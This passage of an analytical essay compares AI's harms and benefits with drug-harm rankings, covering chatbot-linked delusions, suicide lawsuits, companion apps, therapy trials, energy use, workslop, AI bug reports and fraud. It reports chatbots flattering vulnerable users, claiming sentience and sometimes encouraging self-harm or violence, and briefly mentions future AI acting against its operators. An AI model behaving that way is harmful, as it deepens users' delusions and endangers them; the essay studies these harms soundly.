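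Nobody knows how many people are failing to learn skills this way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage records show people using skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are forming new ones. Experiments can measure that, but only for small groups. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. To find out, schools and employers would have to regularly test beginners working without AI, over several years, and compare their results with earlier beginners'.

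## Delusion, suicide and emotional support

Losing a skill rarely puts anyone in danger, but a few people have become delusional or died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Others have become less depressed while using one.

### What "AI psychosis" means

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. "AI psychosis" usually refers to cases in which such symptoms begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that vulnerable users become delusional partly because chatbots flatter them and make things up.

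Many clinicians dislike the term "AI psychosis". It isn't an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, cautions that existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The term is also too broad. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a whole illness. In everyday speech, "AI psychosis" is broader still and can include relying on AI too much, which isn't psychosis. The journalist Becca Caddy writes in TechRadar's *‘They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care’* that people have told her their bosses, colleagues and partners may have AI psychosis.

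Flattery could strengthen a false belief even in someone who reasons well, according to a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). As a simpler example of how this might happen, suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He asks a chatbot, and treats each encouraging reply as twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. After five such replies he should be 78 percent sure, and after ten, 99 percent. His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have encouraged any idea, its replies are not evidence and the chance is still 10 percent.

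Methamphetamine can cause psychosis much more directly. Heavy users may hear voices or become convinced that people are out to harm them. The symptoms usually fade within days or weeks of stopping but last longer in some people. In 2013, Rebecca McKetin and colleagues published a study of 278 people who were dependent on methamphetamine but didn't have schizophrenia or mania. They compared the months when each person used the drug with the months when that person didn't. The chance of psychotic symptoms was 7 percent in a month without the drug and 48 percent in a month with at least 16 days of use.

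That is strong evidence of causation, because the researchers compared people with themselves and the risk rose with the dose. There seems to be no similar study of chatbots. The mechanism would also differ, because methamphetamine acts on the brain whatever the user is thinking about, while a chatbot can only influence someone through what it writes.

### Cause, amplifier or bystander

The best evidence on what chatbots do to people with psychosis comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients for words related to AI. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, or 13 in every 100,000 of all the patients whose notes they searched.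 They then judged what part the chatbot had played.

| Part played by the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object: the patient's delusions came to be about AI | 6 |
| Catalyst: it set off symptoms in someone who had been healthy | 3 |
| Co-author: it developed a harmful story together with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

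Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, and the researchers thought a chatbot had set off the illness in at most three of those 17. Chatbots may still be particularly risky at that stage, because someone whose delusion is only a few weeks old may be easier to talk out of it or further into it.

The researchers found another 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for ordinary things, such as finding recipes. A further 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes didn't mention chatbot use. In such cases, AI may only have supplied the subject of delusions caused by an existing illness. People have long had delusions about the technology of their day. A well-known 1919 psychiatric paper describes patients who believed a machine was influencing them.

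The study probably missed cases, because doctors can't record chatbot use that they don't know about. It also can't show that a particular model caused the harm. Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. But ChatGPT had far more users by then, and more doctors had probably started asking about it.

Moore and colleagues report that Danish researchers found 38 psychiatric patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed them. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the harms included stronger delusions, encouragement of self-harm and worse eating disorders. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) says that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences to The New York Times. These accounts are good evidence that doctors are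 seeing the problem, but not of how common it is.

In individual cases, it is hard to separate causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic and psychotic after taking drugs. The chatbot agreed with his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may well have made him worse, but the doctors attributed the episode to drugs.

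*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after his diagnosis, while his medication was having little effect, so the chatbot didn't start his illness. It may have hindered his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

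*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case that comes closer to psychosis caused by a chatbot. A 13-year-old girl had exchanged thousands of messages with one in the three months before her psychotic episode, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, after a week of cold symptoms and a week without sleep. Infection and lack of sleep can both cause confusion and psychotic symptoms.

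### Nineteen people's chat logs

Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, which doctors' notes seldom do. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers had a language model label the messages using 28 categories, and checked a sample by hand.

All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in all but one log. About 37 percent of its messages described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. It told one user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to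 turn romantic.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few messages, but in about 10 percent it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 17 percent of cases and encouraging it in 33 percent. (One sentence of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, apparently by mistake.) One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

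The researchers chose logs that showed evidence of delusions, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversations. Some of the replies are clearly dangerous, whatever caused the user's illness. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers also found flattery and delusions in chats with GPT-5.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, gives the first large estimates of distress among ordinary users. It reports the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week whose conversations show each sign of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

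| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. If a billion people now use ChatGPT each week and the rates haven't changed, the first row would be 700,000. But OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable.

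These numbers are very large, but they measure signs of illness, not harm done by ChatGPT. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. A random sample of 800 million people would therefore include more than two million with schizophrenia, and others with bipolar disorder. All 560,000 could have been ill before they started using ChatGPT. Some may also have got good advice from it.

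Some of them may not be ill, since OpenAI's detection system, like the questionnaires for AI addiction, produces false positives. In the chat logs, the language model similarly flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all agreed with it about only 82. OpenAI's system will also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them in unusual ways.

Signs of psychosis or mania look far rarer among ChatGPT users than serious harm is among drug users. About one in five people who try cocaine eventually become dependent, and the heaviest methamphetamine users in McKetin's study had psychotic symptoms in nearly half of their months. But OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent covers a single week. The yearly figure would be the same if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6 percent if different people did each week. The amount of harm also depends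 on how many of these people ChatGPT made worse, which OpenAI's estimates don't measure.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013 percent is the share of mental health patients, including people who never used a chatbot, whose notes linked a chatbot to worse psychosis over more than three years. Its similarity to OpenAI's 0.07 percent therefore means little, although they write that it "converges" with that figure.

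### Suicide and the courts

It is particularly hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide, because suicide usually has several causes and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. News reports are also a poor guide to how often this happens. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI, according to ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026). Suicide was the outcome in more than half of the cases whose severity was clear. Chung et al. explain in Stuff (2026) that this reflects what gets reported, not how often each harm occurs.

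Attention to suicide may also lead people to overlook smaller harms. The psychiatrist John Torous points out in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers have no agreed list of harms from AI and no standard ways to measure them.

A 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional relationships with chatbots to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and suicidal acts. Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the paper in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, under a headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper draws on existing research, so it shouldn't count as new evidence that chatbots cause such harm. It also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

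Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies. The best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues report that in November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, and that the next month 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards.

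States began suing OpenAI in 2026, with Florida filing in June and eight others on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

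These are allegations. A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits may still produce useful evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents that researchers rarely see.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after being sued over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December, Character.AI said a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except from accounts belonging to under-18s.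 A company that collects millions of intimate conversations may therefore have to sell them if it goes bankrupt, though the bankruptcy doesn't show that the chatbots caused the deaths.

### Confiding in a companion

Most people who talk to a companion chatbot are in no such danger, but talking to one could still make them unhappier. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

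People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The gap was 0.48, about the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships in the same analysis. Among all users, however, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing.

Confiding in the chatbot seemed to matter too. The gap between companionship users and the rest was 0.28 for people with an average willingness to confide. By the researchers' model, it would be 0.66 for people one standard deviation more willing and would disappear for those one standard deviation less willing. This pattern was clear only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for using the chatbot, and it wasn't significant when they used people's descriptions of the relationship.

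Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study can't show that AI caused the loneliness, because the researchers surveyed people only once. Using chatbots for companionship may have lowered people's wellbeing, or unhappy people may have sought out companions and confided in them more, as the paper acknowledges. It also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

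The researchers found no sign that having few friends matters less to the wellbeing of people who use chatbots for companionship. This counts against the idea that chatbot companions make up for a lack of friends.

Studies that follow people over time can provide better evidence. One found that lonely people turned to chatbots and that this might later make them lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. But a second analysis in the same study found no later fall in social connection, and the researchers urged caution. A two-year study led by Aalto University found that AI companions could comfort people in the short term but draw them away from important relationships later, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. In Aalto University's article of the same title,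 the researcher Talayeh Aledavood stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

Companion apps may also have saved lives. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This evidence is self-reported and, as with reports that a chatbot caused a suicide, nobody can check what would have happened without the chatbot.

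### Chatbots as treatment

The evidence of benefit is stronger for treatment, because researchers have run randomized trials. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues built on a language model trained with dialogues from mental health experts. Its development took more than 100,000 hours of human work, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

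The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the Therabot chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Clinicians usually count a fall of 5 points as meaningful, but the 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect than the full 6.1-point fall. For anxiety, the difference was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large.

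A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they aren't getting the treatment. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's advice from that of the hope and daily attention that came with it. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The results are therefore for a chatbot supervised by staff, which most people don't have when they confide in ChatGPT.

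Reviews that combine many trials find smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average improvement in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies. At that size, the average chatbot user would end up less depressed than about 66 percent of the comparison group. The same review found practically no effect on anxiety (0.03).

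The results of other reviews are less certain. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, which covers 11 trials with 2,220 people, gives an effect of 0.46, but the confidence interval runs from a large benefit to a slight harm. Much of the evidence also comes from older chatbots that don't use language models. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found clear benefits for depression from chatbots that follow rules or choose from prepared replies. The effect of chatbots that generate their own replies may be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

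### Whether design explains the difference

Therabot's success and the delusional chat logs suggest that chatbots help people when experts design them as treatment, and harm people when companies design them to please. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, came close to testing half of this explanation. They randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. They told the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them.

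Compared with no chatbot, the therapy app lowered scores on one depression scale by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT lowered them by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale. The difference between the two chatbots was negligible, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either.

The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, the model behind four-fifths of the chats in the delusion logs. The same model apparently eased low mood in one group and fed delusions in another. The trial participants had about nine conversations, and the researchers excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, whereas some people in the logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. The effect probably depends on the amount of use and the state of the user as well as the product, much as it does with drugs.

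The trials also can't show that chatbots are safe for everyone. If a chatbot made one user in a thousand seriously ill, a trial with 106 users, as in the Therabot group, would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one such person. A product could therefore pass every trial so far, help most depressed users a little, and still seriously harm a million people if a billion used it.

Design still matters for that minority. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, clinicians found 39 percent fewer bad replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The tests measured what the models wrote, not what happened to users. A company could learn more by releasing such an update to a random half of its users first and comparing how often signs of psychosis persisted in each half.

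Drug regulators often discover a medicine's rare side effects only after it goes on sale, from reports by doctors, patients and manufacturers. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to do something similar by sharing anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities.

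## Who else is harmed or helped

AI can harm people who never chose to use it, such as a volunteer who has to check a false security report that a stranger produced with AI. Economists call such harms externalities. *Drug harms in the UK* scored harm to people other than the user on seven criteria, which together made up 54% of the total weight. Most later drug rankings used the same criteria with small changes, according to *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*.

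| Harm to others | Weight | Example with drugs | What AI use could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic cost | 12.8 | Health care, policing, lost work | Time spent repairing bad output, fewer jobs for beginners |
| Injury | 11.5 | Violence, road accidents | Violence that a chatbot encouraged |
| Crime | 10.2 | Theft | Fraud |
| Family adversities | 8.9 | Family breakdown, child neglect | Conflict over heavy chatbot use |
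| Environmental damage | 3.8 | Toxic waste, discarded needles | Emissions, water use |
| International damage | 3.8 | Deforestation, unstable countries | Badly paid data labelling abroad |
| Community | 3.2 | Weaker social ties | Less help between colleagues, distrust of what people see |

Nobody can calculate a score for AI from these weights. The panel set them by comparing no harm with the harm of the worst drug under each heading, so they don't measure how much harm AI does.

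The evidence on AI is thinnest for injury and family trouble. A drunk driver can kill a stranger, but using a chatbot doesn't impair someone's driving afterward. Still, in delusional users' chat logs, some chatbots encouraged violence, and some Reddit users described conflict with people close to them. Nobody has counted how often relatives or strangers are harmed as a result.

### Electricity, water and neighbours

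A simple question to a chatbot takes about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, roughly what a television uses in ten seconds. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) lists three similar estimates: 0.24 Wh from Google, 0.34 Wh from OpenAI's chief executive and 0.3 Wh from the research group Epoch AI. A standard request to an agent takes about 1.1 Wh, and a request that involves reasoning takes about 50 Wh, counting only the processors.

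Someone who asks 50 simple questions a day uses about 15 Wh. The European Union's economy uses about 17,000 Wh a day for each resident, so those questions add less than 0.1 percent. But a programmer whose agent handles 100 reasoning requests a day would use 5,000 Wh, or 29 percent of the amount per resident. One person's chat use is therefore trivial for the climate, but heavy use of agents may not be.

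AI-focused data centres used about 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, around 0.5 percent of the world's total. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their consumption rose by 50 percent that year and projects that it will triple by 2030. Data centres of all kinds would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The agency expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2 percent of worldwide emissions from electricity.

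Google estimated in 2025 that a typical Gemini text prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. The estimate includes cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres of all kinds directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. American public water systems take in more than 66 billion litres every day, so the direct use is small nationally, although a single large site can matter a great deal to a dry town.

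Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. They can raise or lower other people's bills. Where power is scarce, new demand can force expensive investment and push prices up, but where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay for it. Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection, which would put a power station in the neighbourhood as well as a data centre.

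### Work passed on to colleagues

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, so the recipient has to do the thinking. The best-known figures come from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers by the company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 percent had received workslop in the past month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. The same page advertises BetterUp's product as a way to get more out of AI.

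BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. If every employee cost the company $186 a month, the annual total would be $22 million. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $74 a month.

The survey also can't show how much of this burden is new. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees produced bad memos and slides long before AI. It also reports that health care providers complain about patients sending them long AI-written diagnoses based on fitness tracker data, which does sound new.

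*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 percent of desk workers had received workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. They estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month on it, or about 2 percent of a full-time job. The paper's own survey was of staff at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. In that survey, 187 respondents complained that AI had shifted work to the recipient.

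Even a small burden on each reader can cancel the sender's gain. If AI saves someone an hour on a report but each of five readers needs an extra 20 minutes to understand it, the readers lose 100 minutes in total, 40 more than the sender saved. A study that timed only the sender would show a gain. Telling readers about the AI might help them check the right parts, but Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed their AI use lost others' trust and seemed less competent, which gives senders a reason not to disclose it.

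AI may also weaken ties between colleagues, even when the work is good. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), people read descriptions of AI use at work and then said whether they would ask colleagues for help. AI use made them less inclined to ask, but using the model in a shared workspace visible to colleagues protected against this. The study measured only intentions in imagined situations, but its results fit the trial in which people who gave up AI turned to colleagues and relatives instead. However, colleagues who are asked fewer questions are also interrupted less.

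### False reports, then real ones

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and the people who maintain it are often volunteers. One such program, curl, transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project used to pay a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw. A stranger hoping for the bounty could use a language model to produce a plausible report in minutes, and a maintainer then had to work out whether the flaw existed.

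Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, tried several defences. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he required people to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

A month later the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that false AI reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15 or 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, which was at least the rate before AI reports became common. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

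Good reports were exhausting too. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. A real flaw in software that billions of devices run is much harder to put off than a nonsense report, which a maintainer can delete with a clear conscience.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's own request. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the fix proposed for the last would have created the reported flaw. Stenberg found the reports good but too long, and thought the service labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. He may leave the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

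### Fraud and fake images

Criminals use language models to write scam messages and other kinds of AI to make deepfakes, realistic fake pictures, videos or voices of real people. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested scam emails on 101 volunteers. Twelve percent clicked the link in a mass-produced email. An AI system that researched each person online and wrote a tailored email got 54 percent to click, the same as human experts did. The study measured clicks, not money lost, but it suggests that criminals can now send scam emails as effective as an expert's without paying an expert.

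Individual losses to fraud can be huge. In 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee of the engineering firm Arup had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were deepfakes. This case doesn't show how common such fraud is.

Fake sexual images cause harm that can't be measured in money. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15 percent of American high school students knew of an AI-made image of this kind showing someone connected with their school. The share of students who were victims could be far lower, because a whole school can hear about one image. This harm doesn't fit easily into the drug ranking, because its "crime" heading covers only crimes committed for gain.

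AI use is also linked to crime in a different way than drug use is. Some people who are dependent on heroin or crack steal to pay for the next dose. Fraudsters use AI because it makes fraud cheaper, and don't commit fraud to pay for AI. Treating compulsive AI users would therefore not reduce this fraud, but controls on what the tools will produce might.

### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees to see whether jobs had disappeared since ChatGPT's release. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the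 start, the exposed jobs had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110, a number 19 percent lower in the exposed jobs.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, with little sign of extra departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

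The researchers stress that this doesn't prove AI is the cause. The gap remained when they left out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, so two popular alternative explanations look weak. But the gap shrank when they accounted for education, and it was larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Some of the differences also began before ChatGPT. The findings are a good reason to worry about graduates, but they don't reliably explain why any particular graduate has no job.

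If AI is the cause, the harm is almost the opposite of a drug's, which reduces the work people do by making them ill or absent. Beginners would lose jobs because AI does the work well enough, or because employers believe that it does. Employers and their customers may gain from the same change, but that does little for someone who can't get a first job.

### One person's use and the industry's

A user who pastes unchecked text into a report directly harms a colleague, and can prevent this by checking the text first. But one user can do almost nothing about the price of electricity in Virginia by sending fewer prompts, because that price depends far more on where companies build data centers and who pays for the power lines.

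ChatGPT messages account for very little of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. At 0.3 Wh each, the 2.5 billion daily messages in mid-2025 add up to 0.27 TWh a year, under 0.2 percent of what those data centres used in 2025. Even if each message took ten times as much, the share would be below 2 percent. The rest went to other companies' services, training, agents, video and other work. Individual users still matter, because companies cite user numbers when they raise money to build more data centres, but one person who stops asking ChatGPT simple questions does very little for the climate.

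The drug comparison blurs the distinction between harm from use and harm from production because the British panel put both into one score. A drug got points for violence by people who take it and for the forests that growers cut down to supply them. This is reasonable for cocaine, since most of the trade exists to supply people who want the drug's effects, though one person quitting would have little effect on deforestation. A single score for AI would make someone who uses it to translate a letter partly responsible for the harm done by a deepfake gang and a gas turbine. It would also let a company respond to complaints about its power station by shifting responsibility to its customers.

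*Drug harms in the UK* says that an ideal model, unlike the panel's, would separate the harm of taking a drug from the harm caused by the system for controlling it. Prison and gang violence, for example, depend on the law as well as the drug. Similarly, much of the harm that White attributes to AI, such as the mistreatment of people who label disturbing material, comes from how companies chose to build it. Companies could pay those workers properly without changing what the assistant does for its users.

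More capable systems could also cause harm on a much larger scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. These dangers don't depend on whether today's users benefit or lose control of their use, so the comparison with cocaine doesn't help in judging them. A model that everybody used sensibly, and that made them all more productive, could still be dangerous in these ways.

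### People who gain without using AI

The clearest benefit to bystanders comes from the reports that wore out curl's maintainers. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and nearly every report now seems to involve AI. Fixing these vulnerabilities protects even people who have never heard of curl. Each fix is probably a small gain, because almost all the flaws were minor, and the Anthropic scan mostly found problems that no user had run into. Criminals can also find flaws with the same tools, and a fix protects a device only once somebody installs it. On balance, the public probably benefits, while a handful of maintainers give up their evenings to do the work.

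Once a mathematical result is published, anyone can build on it, including mathematicians who refuse to use chatbots. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. Most people outside mathematics will notice no difference for years, if ever, so the result is better evidence of what the technology can do than of how much it has helped the public so far.

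Ordinary users pass on smaller benefits. Danielle Navarro used a coding agent to extend a statistical package, which could save other researchers from wrong answers in work that can affect patients. Alibaba's customers also felt slightly better served when support workers had an AI assistant. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. That would be a large benefit, but it assumes that industry overcomes the barriers to using AI this way, whereas data centres already use power.

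### A ranking with no column for benefits

The drug panel deliberately left out benefits. *Drug harms in the UK* lists as a limitation that "we scored only harms", and says that all drugs have some benefit to the user at first, or nobody would take them. The panel wanted to compare drugs with one another and to test whether British law treated the worst ones most strictly. The omission is a limited problem for that purpose. It would matter for a drug like morphine, but the panel excluded prescription use.

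Leaving out benefits matters much more for a tool than for a drug. A drug's score is a weighted sum of harms, none of which can be less than zero, so a product that does nothing gets the best possible score. The scores for harm to others also rise with the number of users, so a product that many people adopt because it is useful will tend to look worse than a useless one that nobody buys. An ambulance service would get points for road accidents, exhaust fumes and cost to the taxpayer, with nothing subtracted for the patients it helps. For curl's year with AI, the score would include Stenberg's lost evenings but not the 81 vulnerabilities.

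Critics can fairly reply that the drug trade has benefits too. The panel acknowledges that alcohol and tobacco provide work and tax, and that even illegal production and dealing bring in income that partly offsets the harm. If defenders of AI count the wages of people who build data centres, they also have to count the wages of people who grow coca. It would be better to give both little weight, because wages are a cost of making the product and most of these workers could do something else. Benefits that come from what the product does, like a repaired program or a correct dose, are stronger. Cocaine has a few of these, mainly in nose surgery, but recreational use adds hardly any for people who don't take it.

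Critics can also rightly say that a gain to one person doesn't cancel harm to another. Suppose a data centre brings $10 million a year in benefits to people around the world and adds $2 million to the bills of the people nearby. The total is positive, but the neighbours are still $2 million worse off unless somebody pays them. Economists distinguish between a change in which the winners could compensate the losers and one in which they actually do, which leaves nobody worse off.

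A positive total is therefore a reason not to ban the product, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harms. For some of them the answer is fairly simple. Electricity regulators can set tariffs that charge data centres for the lines and power stations they require. In May, Stenberg asked the companies that build products on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could hire more people to deal with the reports, though he didn't expect much to change. It is less clear who would compensate a teenager for a fake picture, or a graduate for a job that no one advertised.
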